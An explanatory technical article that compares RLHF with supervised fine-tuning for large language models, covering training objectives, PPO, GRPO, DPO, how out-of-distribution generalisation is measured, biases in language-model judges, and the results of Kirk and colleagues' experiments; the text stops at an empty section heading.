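# How RLHF compares with supervised fine-tuning on out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models

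## What are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and what does it mean to generalise?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both adapt a large language model after its initial training. SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, which a second model scores according to human preferences. Developers of chat assistants commonly use SFT first and then RLHF. Researchers disagree about how much each method contributes to the finished model's performance on inputs unlike those in its training data.

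Both methods start from a pretrained model. Pretraining adjusts a neural network's parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

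### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT repeats the next-token exercise on a much smaller set of prompts, each with a good answer attached. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the example answer. The loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the answer's unlikely tokens dominate the sum. Pretraining uses the same formula, as Lambert points out, except that in SFT practitioners leave the prompt's tokens out, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions.

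Supervised fine-tuning is imitation in a fairly strict sense. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls it the behaviourist approach, in which the model copies good summaries, for example, without anyone stating what makes a summary good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms, since both depart from the example. The paper also notes that the model learns to imitate any poor examples in the data.

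### RLHF, step by step

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT.

It begins with SFT. Some 40 contractors supplied example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with those answers attached.

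Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs. It is a copy of the SFT model with a different final layer, so that it outputs a single number $r_\phi(x, y)$ for a prompt and an answer. Its loss is

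$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. Only differences matter here. A score of 3 has no meaning until one knows what other answers to the same prompt score.

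Last comes reinforcement learning proper, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of $\log\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\right]$. It is zero when the model behaves like the SFT model and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) set it to 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. At that value, the penalty subtracts about 0.23 points of reward from an answer that the model now gives a hundred times as often as the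 SFT model did, which is small if the reward model rates the answer a full point higher.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. They also tried weakening the penalty. Human judges found that light optimisation improved the summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

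### One Reddit post through both methods

Stiennon and colleagues chose the task of summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In one of their examples, a 20-year-old man asks for advice the day before his first ever date. He will pick the girl up and cycle with her for half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim, and he is nervous and excited. In his own summary, he describes a first date after three years in a relationship, mentions the beach, says he is terrified, and asks what to bring and do.

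If this post is in the training set, SFT uses the young man's summary as its only target. At the position of "terrified", training raises the probability of that word, although the post mentions only being a bit scared. It does not raise the probability of "nervous", which would have been more accurate, or of mentioning the cycling, which his summary leaves out.

In RLHF, a reward model first learns what it can from people's choices between pairs of summaries, about 64,000 pairs in this dataset. The language model then writes its own summary of the post and receives one score for the entire text, with no indication of which words earned it. A good summary can score well even if it doesn't resemble the young man's, and low scores for bad summaries give the model evidence about what to avoid. Lambert describes the contrast with supervised fine-tuning as one between updates per token and feedback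 on the whole response. RLHF also trains the model on text it wrote itself (on-policy data), which some researchers think matters for generalisation.

The SFT model's summary of this post mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago but leaves out that it is his first. The RLHF model's summary includes the first date, the cycling, his nerves and his request for tips. The researchers picked this example because it is short, so it is little more than an illustration. But when labellers rated summaries in general, RLHF improved most over SFT on coverage of the post's important information.

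### PPO, GRPO and some close relatives of RLHF

The objective $J(\theta)$ specifies what to maximise but not how. Early RLHF usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeatedly samples a batch of answers from the current model, then makes several passes over that batch, raising the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the others. An additional network, the value model, predicts the expected reward. To stop any one batch from changing the model too much, PPO clips the incentive to change a choice's probability. With the paper's example setting, changing it by more than 20 per cent in the favoured direction brings no further gain.

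*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a substitute for PPO that needs less computation because it has no value model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers (64 in that work) and uses their average reward as the expected reward. It subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the two good ones count as +1 and the two bad ones as −1.

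DPO, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF but involves neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers from the model. It rests on a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

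where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log\left[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

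The equivalence applies to the ideal solution. It does not guarantee that real models trained with DPO and PPO will behave alike on prompts outside the training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, lists this as an open question.

Best-of-N uses the reward model without reinforcement learning or any change to the model's parameters. The SFT model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Kirk and colleagues used N = 16, which means generating sixteen answers for every one delivered, so hardly anyone deploys it. It is useful as a control in experiments. If best-of-N beats SFT by as much as RLHF does, the improvement comes from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning. However, best-of-N needs the reward model to score answers to the unfamiliar inputs, whereas a model that has finished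 RLHF answers without it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, replaced the reward model with a function that checks each answer. An answer that passes, for instance by matching the known solution to a mathematics problem, earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. RLVR is a source of reward that developers often combine with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the two are easily confused. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, ran it with a trained reward model. Evidence about RLVR applies to RLHF only to the extent that the result comes from the reinforcement learning rather than the reward.

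### What the usual comparison compares

Papers on "RLHF versus SFT" usually compare SFT alone with SFT followed by RLHF, rather than two alternative treatments of the same pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues all started reinforcement learning from their SFT models.

The RLHF model has had all the training the SFT model had, plus tens of thousands of human judgements and a good deal more computation. In the summarisation work, reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for the SFT model because of the expense. If an RLHF model outperforms an SFT model in such a comparison, the cause may be the method or the extra data. InstructGPT adds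 another difference, because its default version also mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning to repair losses on public benchmarks.

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of RLHF by testing a finished commercial model. In the recipes that Lambert describes, RLHF is one of several stages, alongside RLVR and, in some recent models, a final step that merges several specialist models into one. The useful evidence comes from models that researchers trained specifically for the comparison, which tend to be small by the standards of 2026.

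### What counts as a new input

A model generalises when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. These inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source. For example, a new Reddit post is ID for a model trained on Reddit posts. The difference between the training and test sources is called the distribution shift.

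Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For general instructions, their OOD tests included prompts that ask for several dependent steps. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, moved from an engineers' question forum to a cookery forum, and from safety training about cybercrime to prompts about violence. These shifts differ in both kind and size. Going from Reddit to the news changes the topic, register and expected length of a summary, while the two forums share a format and differ mainly in subject and in what their readers consider a good answer.

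"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) also refers only to data unlike the fine-tuning data. A modern language model's pretraining text almost certainly included news articles and recipes, so a good OOD score on them may reflect an ability the model kept from pretraining rather than a general skill it learned from Reddit summaries.

### Three claims to keep apart

Lambert writes that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction fine-tuning, another name for SFT. A sentence like that can carry any of these meanings:

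- RLHF scores higher than SFT on OOD inputs.
- RLHF loses less than SFT when the inputs change from ID to OOD. (The amount lost, ID score minus OOD score, is the generalisation gap.)
- RLHF's advantage over SFT grows with the size of the shift.

Invented scores show how they come apart.

| | ID | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| RLHF, case A | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| RLHF, case B | 60 | 52 | 40 |

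In case A, RLHF scores 20 points higher than SFT on every test and loses exactly as much as SFT does, so it is the better model but no more robust. In case B, RLHF scores 8 points lower on the second test than on the first, and 20 points lower on the third. SFT loses 10 and 30, so RLHF's lead grows from 20 points to 22 and then 30. A small drop doesn't by itself show that a model is good, because a model that scores 5 on all three tests has no drop at all.

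The claim that RLHF loses less performance out of distribution is closely related to the claim that its advantage grows with the shift. On scores like these, the change in RLHF's lead from the ID test to an OOD test equals SFT's gap minus RLHF's gap, so if RLHF has the smaller gap on one OOD test, its lead has grown since the ID test. The second claim also requires the lead to keep widening over at least two OOD tests, with a justification for saying that one is further from the training data than the other. A developer choosing between two models for a known new use only needs their OOD scores on that use. The trend matters to anyone who wants to predict how the models will compare on inputs more unusual than any in the tests.

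## How is generalisation to new inputs measured, and when do the measures disagree?

Every measure of generalisation starts from a model's average score on a set of test inputs. In most RLHF research, this score is a win rate, the share of test inputs on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, the score is usually accuracy. Researchers compare ID and OOD scores in several ways, and the comparison they choose can determine which model appears to generalise better.

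### The measures and a worked example

$S_{\text{ID}}$ and $S_{\text{OOD}}$ are a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, and $H$ is its head-to-head win rate, the share of inputs on which a judge prefers its answer to a particular rival's.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| OOD score | $S_{\text{OOD}}$ | Good answers to new inputs, whatever the ID score |
| Generalisation gap (smaller is better) | $S_{\text{ID}} - S_{\text{OOD}}$ | Losing few points, even from a low start |
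| Share of the ID score kept | $S_{\text{OOD}} / S_{\text{ID}}$ | Losing a small fraction of the score |
| Change in head-to-head win rate | $H_{\text{OOD}} - H_{\text{ID}}$ | Gaining ground on one rival |
| Accuracy on $n$ checkable tasks | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ passes}]$ | Correct final answers |

Here are some invented win rates against a reference:

| | ID | OOD | Gap | Share kept |
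|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| RLHF | 55 | 33 | 22 | 60% |

RLHF scores 13 points higher than SFT on OOD inputs and keeps a larger share of its ID score. But its score falls by 22 points from ID to OOD, while SFT's falls by 20, so SFT has the smaller gap and RLHF's lead shrinks from 15 points to 13. The last two columns therefore rank the two models differently on robustness.

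Comparing the share of wins kept can also mislead, because the ranking reverses if we count losses instead. Losses rise from 60 to 80 for SFT, an increase of a third, and from 45 to 67 for RLHF, an increase of about half, so SFT looks more robust on the same data.

A ratio of scores also requires a meaningful zero. Reward model scores have none, since only differences between them matter. On multiple-choice tests, zero should be the score expected from guessing, which is 25 per cent when questions have four options. A model that falls from 60 to 30 per cent on such a test keeps half its score but only 5 of the 35 points by which it beat guessing.

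The head-to-head win rate cannot be calculated from the table. If both models' answers beat the reference, the win rate against the reference counts them as equal, although a judge comparing them directly might prefer one. On AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions from public datasets, Kirk and colleagues found that SFT and RLHF had similar gaps, but RLHF's head-to-head win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on the ID test. They concluded that RLHF generalises better even on this shift, and that researchers need several metrics. But with 500 prompts in each test set, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in five. A model's head-to-head rate can also rise when both models get much worse, as long as its rival gets worse faster.

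### Small gaps and hard tests

A model's performance may drop only slightly on new inputs because it has learned little about the task. Karouzos and colleagues scored the pretrained model OLMo-3-7B before any fine-tuning and got win rates of 41.8 on Reddit posts and 39.1 on news articles, a gap of under 3 points. They then fine-tuned it on summaries from both sources and applied DPO with Reddit preferences. Its win rates rose to 87.8 on Reddit and 66.9 on news, so the gap grew to 21 points even though the model was far better at both tasks.

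The gap also combines the effect of unfamiliar inputs with that of a harder test. Llama-3.1-8B, another pretrained model in the same experiments, scored 45.0 on Reddit and 16.0 on news before fine-tuning, a gap of 29 points when neither source was yet "in-distribution". Some of the gap that such a model shows after training on Reddit must therefore come from the news test itself, where the articles may be harder to summarise or the reference summaries harder to beat.

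One way around this is to compare the model with an "oracle", a second copy of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on data from the test's own source. Both models then face equally difficult inputs. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) did this with prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. In one case, on prompts from month 7, a model trained on the first few months of prompts lost 53 per cent of comparisons to an oracle trained on everything up to that month, and tied 15 per cent. The method requires an extra model for each new source. The study used only SFT, so its results don't cover RLHF, but the same design would work for comparing the two.

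### Tests with checkable answers

Accuracy can be measured without a judge or a reference answer of debatable quality. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics and measured their accuracy on programming problems and graduate-level science questions. Because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, they averaged over several attempts per problem on some tests, using ten for each competition problem in AIME24.

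Accuracy does not measure tone, clarity or whether the answer was what the person needed, which are the main things RLHF is meant to improve. Most evidence based on accuracy therefore concerns RLVR. A model could also become more accurate on new problems while its explanations got worse, and the score would not show the decline.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers have tested models on several quite different changes of input.

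| What changes | Training inputs | Test inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Posts from Reddit's relationships forum | Posts from other Reddit forums | Kirk and colleagues |
| Register | Informal Reddit posts | Formal news articles | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Length | Posts of under 245 words | Longer posts | Kirk and colleagues |
| Number of instructions | Mostly single instructions | Summarise the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance | Kirk and colleagues |
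| Rules | A card game in which a jack counts as 10 | The same game with a jack counting as 11 | Invented example |
| Domain | Mathematics problems | Programming and science problems | Ren and colleagues |

Most real shifts, such as the move from Reddit to news, combine several of these differences, so it's hard to tell which one caused a drop in the score. The cause is easier to identify in the topic and length tests because each splits a single dataset. Kirk and colleagues split the preference data in the same way as the example summaries, so the test posts were new to both the reward model and the SFT model. But such shifts can be mild. The study's SFT models lost almost no performance on the topic split or on another split by emotional tone, though the length split was harder.

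### Why nobody can yet say which shift is larger

The claim that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift depends on ranking shifts by size. There is no obvious way to decide whether going from short posts to long ones is a bigger change than going from one instruction to three.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines the size of a shift in two ways. One is the generalisation gap, so a shift is large if the model does much worse on the test data. The other is a divergence, a number computed from the training and test data that is near zero when they are alike. The first definition is circular for comparing RLHF with SFT, because if a large shift is one on which SFT does much worse, RLHF's lead over SFT will tend to grow with shift size more or less by construction.

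Divergences avoid the circularity, but it is unclear whether they capture what matters. Seegmiller and Preum note that earlier robustness work mostly assumed a shift rather than measuring it. They tried BLEU, which measures shared phrases; perplexity, which measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts; and MAUVE and the Δ-score, which compare numerical representations of the texts' content. MAUVE scores run from 0 (very different) to 1 (near-identical).

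| New prompts come from | Average MAUVE | Losses to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Other groups of users | 0.61 | about 87% |
| A later month | 0.54 | about 44% |
| Another place | 0.05 | about 88% |

Changing the group of users is the smallest of the three shifts by MAUVE, yet it harmed performance about as much as changing the location and twice as much as the passage of time. Part of this mismatch may come from the design, because the oracle's training data for the time shifts included the same early months as the other model's, which probably made the two models more alike. Among the time shifts, longer delays went with lower MAUVE and more losses. A divergence may therefore be able to rank shifts of one kind but not compare shifts of different kinds.

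Another problem is that some of what changes is not in the prompts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide shifts into observable and unobservable parts and argue that established corrections deal only with the observable part. For example, two forums might have very similar questions while their readers want different things from an answer, and a measure of divergence between the questions would not detect that difference.

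An independent measure of shift size would have to exclude the scores of the models being compared and put changes in length, topic and rules on one scale. It would also have to specify which data it measures distance from, since RLHF uses example answers, preference pairs and further prompts, which may come from different sources. Researchers would need to check the measure on other models, whose performance should drop more on tests with larger measured shifts. Until such a measure exists, the experiments can support little more than the claim that RLHF's advantage was larger on the harder test.

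### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

Ren and colleagues distinguish retention, where fine-tuning leaves an existing ability intact, from acquisition, where the model learns something that carries over to new inputs. They point out that many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning measure retention, often in models that were already instruction-tuned, although people cite these comparisons as evidence about generalisation more broadly.

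Distinguishing generalisation from retention requires the OOD score from before fine-tuning. The pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base solved 37.5 per cent of the problems on a programming test. After SFT on one set of mathematics solutions it solved 55.1 per cent, and after SFT on another set only 20.4 per cent. A reinforcement learning run that left the score at 37.5 per cent would look impressive next to the second SFT model and poor next to the first, even though it had not changed the programming score. A model can also retain its score because training changed it very little, so retention is weak evidence of generalisation unless the model has improved at the task it was trained on.

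### Choosing which model to test

Researchers try several training settings and save copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way, so they must choose which model to report. For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT and five for RLHF. They chose among these using loss for SFT and reward for RLHF, both measured on held-out ID data, since a developer would not normally have OOD data.

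Picking whichever model did best on the news articles instead would have made those articles an unfair test. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the best of five is inflated more than the best of three, so RLHF would have gained an advantage from having more attempts.

Choosing on ID data can also mislead, because the ID test may be too easy to distinguish the candidates. Ren and colleagues trained two SFT models for the same number of steps, one making eight passes over 2,500 examples and the other a single pass over 20,000. The first scored 94.9 per cent and the second 92.9 per cent on MATH500, an ID mathematics test, but on the OOD science questions they scored 59.9 and 46.8. The harder AIME24 problems, also ID, did separate them (61.7 against 48.0).

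Ren and colleagues also found that OOD scores often fell early in SFT, then recovered and eventually passed the starting model's. The ID mathematics scores recovered sooner, so a researcher who stops training once ID performance looks acceptable can end up measuring OOD performance at its lowest point. This is a good reason to train for longer and to publish scores from the whole run, though it doesn't justify using the OOD test to choose checkpoints.

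### Language models as judges

Most researchers now measure win rates with a language model as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive. The model receives the prompt and two answers, and judges which answer is better. Researchers usually randomise the order of the answers because some judges favour whichever comes first.

Researchers usually check a language model used as a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. People also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement is not a sensible target. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as their judge and had three people label 60 items from each of two forums. The judge agreed with people 62 to 80 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 69 to 77 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human labellers in a similar way.

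Raw agreement can overstate how well a judge matches human preferences. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a standard set of human preferences and found agreement of 79 to 85 per cent, but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute the difference to chance, which can explain only part of it. With three equally likely verdicts, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

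Even high agreement between people and models may mean only that both respond to the same surface features, a concern raised in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A judge that works well on ID inputs may also miss what matters on OOD ones. Karouzos and colleagues found almost no generalisation gap between an engineering forum and a cookery forum. One of their models, trained on the engineering forum, was asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the bird, and it mostly discussed dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the cookery win rates of models trained only on engineering fell by 3 to 4 points, so the original judge had missed part of the gap.

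The bias that matters most for comparing RLHF with SFT is a preference for longer answers. There are two common ways to measure it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge would call a tie. The bias is then

$$b = P(\text{prefers longer}) - P(\text{prefers shorter}).$$

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) instead uses pairs in which one answer is better, and calculates the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

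Recent results vary a good deal by judge and by method:

- Soumik found biases of +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answer. Four of the five judges had a larger bias towards answers with headings, bullets and similar formatting.
- Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found that ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. Their English prompts came from AlpacaEval and the CNN/*Daily Mail* articles, both of which Kirk and colleagues used as OOD tests.
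- In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) associates a doubling of length with a gain of 1.3 places in the judges' rankings. Some of that may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can contain more useful information.
- Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. They used a single set of instructions for the judges and warn against generalising from it.

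Judges may still favour longer answers, so researchers need to measure this bias for their particular judge and task. Kirk and colleagues observe that RLHF models tend to write longer answers than other models. A judge biased towards length would therefore give RLHF a bonus on both ID and OOD inputs. If the bonus is the same on both, it exaggerates RLHF's advantage over SFT but doesn't change the generalisation gap. But if RLHF's answers become even longer relative to SFT's on OOD inputs, the bonus grows too, and RLHF's advantage will seem to increase with the shift even if its answers are no better. Publishing each model's average answer length on each test set would reveal this. Researchers can also use length-controlled win rates, which statistically adjust the judge's verdicts for the difference in length.

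## What did the first controlled comparison find?

Kirk and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to compare SFT and RLHF on inputs unlike their training data. RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set, whether or not the inputs resembled the training data. The results were mixed on whether RLHF's scores dropped less than SFT's on unfamiliar inputs, and the claim that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs differ more from the training data rests mainly on one test set.

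### Earlier tests on unfamiliar inputs

Before this work, researchers had mostly tested RLHF models on the same kind of input as in training. Stiennon and colleagues were an exception. They took models they had fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, gave them news articles to summarise, and asked people to rate the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Model (parameters) | Average length in characters | Quality of news summaries |
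|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only (6.7 billion) | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit (6.7 billion) | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit (1.3 billion) | 166 | 4.86 |
| RLHF on Reddit (6.7 billion) | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news (6.7 billion) | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |

The larger RLHF model scored 0.84 points higher than the SFT model of the same size and came close to a model trained on news. Even the small RLHF model beat the large SFT one. The large SFT model did slightly worse than the pretrained model, which had only seen some example summaries in its prompt, so at this size learning to imitate Reddit summaries did not help the model summarise news.

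Some of RLHF's lead probably comes from its longer summaries, which averaged 48 characters more than SFT's. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.38 more points for the SFT model and 0.87 more for the RLHF model. At those rates, 48 characters correspond to between 0.2 and 0.4 points, at most half the lead.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" concluded that human feedback models "generalize much better to new domains" than supervised ones. The ratings do show that RLHF scored higher on news. They are less useful for comparing how much each model's quality dropped from Reddit to news, because the raters had different instructions for news. For instance, they were told to care less about smooth sentences, so a 5 on news doesn't mean quite the same thing as a 5 on Reddit.

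Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labellers did. This suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 contractors, but the test changed only the judges, not the prompts. The researchers also tried kinds of prompt that were very rare in the fine-tuning data. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, while GPT-3 needed more careful prompting. They assessed these examples qualitatively, without scoring them, and compared InstructGPT only with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether SFT alone would have done just as well on these prompts.

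### The models and the tests

Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta. They compared SFT, SFT followed by RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, which controlled for the effect of the reward model.

For summarisation, they trained their own models on about 120,000 Reddit posts. To save computation, they updated only the last 20 per cent of the network's layers. The ID test used more Reddit posts, and the OOD test used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

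For instruction following, they used existing models. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, had built a set of tools for studying RLHF cheaply and released an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO model, all derived from LLaMA 7B. The example answers for SFT came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and the preferences came from crowdworkers. Kirk and colleagues tested these models on three sets of instructions:

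- The ID test was a new batch of instructions, generated in the same way as the training set. A new batch meant that nobody could have used it to train or choose the models.
- AlpacaEval, the first OOD test, combines instructions from five public collections.
- Sequential Instructions, the second OOD test, contains prompts with several related steps. Kirk and colleagues generated it with text-davinci-003. One prompt asks the model to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each one belongs there.

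GPT-4 judged each model's answers against a reference answer. People wrote the references for summarisation, and text-davinci-003 wrote them for instruction following. The SFT model for instruction following was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, so it was unlikely to achieve a win rate much above 50 per cent.

### RLHF scored higher everywhere, but its gap was smaller on only one test

Kirk and colleagues published the win rates as bar charts without exact values, but the order of the methods is clear.

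| Training inputs | OOD test | Order of win rates, ID and OOD | Generalisation gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Generated instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Generated instructions | Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | RLHF's clearly smaller than SFT's |

RLHF beat SFT on both ID tests and all three OOD tests. For AlpacaEval, one of the OOD tests, Dubois and colleagues had already paid crowdworkers to compare these models' answers with text-davinci-003's on the same 805 instructions. The crowdworkers preferred the PPO model's answer 55.1 per cent of the time and the SFT model's 44.3 per cent (both ±1.7 points). This 11-point lead is good evidence that RLHF scores higher on new inputs, although the same crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62 per cent of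 the time and RLHF's answers were much longer.

On news articles, every method did much worse than on the ID test, and none clearly lost less than the others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no method has a particular advantage in generalisation "specifically in this setting". On AlpacaEval, the gaps from ID performance were again about equal across methods, although RLHF's head-to-head win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on the ID test. Best-of-16 gained about as much against SFT, so if this small rise is real, the reward model may be enough to explain it without reinforcement learning.

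RLHF lost clearly less performance than SFT out of distribution only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues mentioned two hypotheses for why RLHF might generalise better but tested neither. Their other main finding was that RLHF makes a model's answers to the same prompt much less varied.

Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarisation but lost to it at following instructions. The reason is not obvious, and Kirk and colleagues left the question open. The tasks differ a lot, and so do the training procedures, since two different teams trained the models.

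### The reward model coped well with news

A reward model could generalise badly even if the language model generalises well, and vice versa. Kirk and colleagues tested their summarisation reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. It picked the summary people preferred 75.8 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6 per cent for news articles.

A fall of 4.2 points sounds like a modest failure to generalise. But people also agree with each other less about news summaries, about 66 per cent of the time against 70 per cent for Reddit, so no reward model could do as well on news. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each labeller picks the majority's favourite with probability $p$. Two labellers then agree with probability

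$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Given that labellers agreed with each other 70 per cent of the time on Reddit and 66 per cent on news, a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeller's choice about 82 per cent of the time on Reddit and 78 per cent on news. Labellers' disagreement could therefore account for roughly 3 of the 4.2 points. This estimate treats every pair as equally difficult, which is surely wrong, but it supports the view of Kirk and colleagues that the reward model may have lost no real ability on news. Stiennon and colleagues had found much the same with their own larger reward model, which agreed with labellers on 66.5 per cent of news comparisons, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9 per cent.

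This helps explain why best-of-16 had the same gap on news as SFT. Best-of-16 can only choose among summaries that the SFT model writes. If the SFT model wrote worse summaries and the reward model also got worse at choosing among them, the gap should have been larger than SFT's. It wasn't, so the drop in quality seems to come from the SFT model's writing.

There are no equivalent accuracy figures for the instruction-following reward model, so it is unclear whether it remained accurate on Sequential Instructions, the one test on which RLHF had a clearly smaller gap.

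### Five smaller models and three milder shifts

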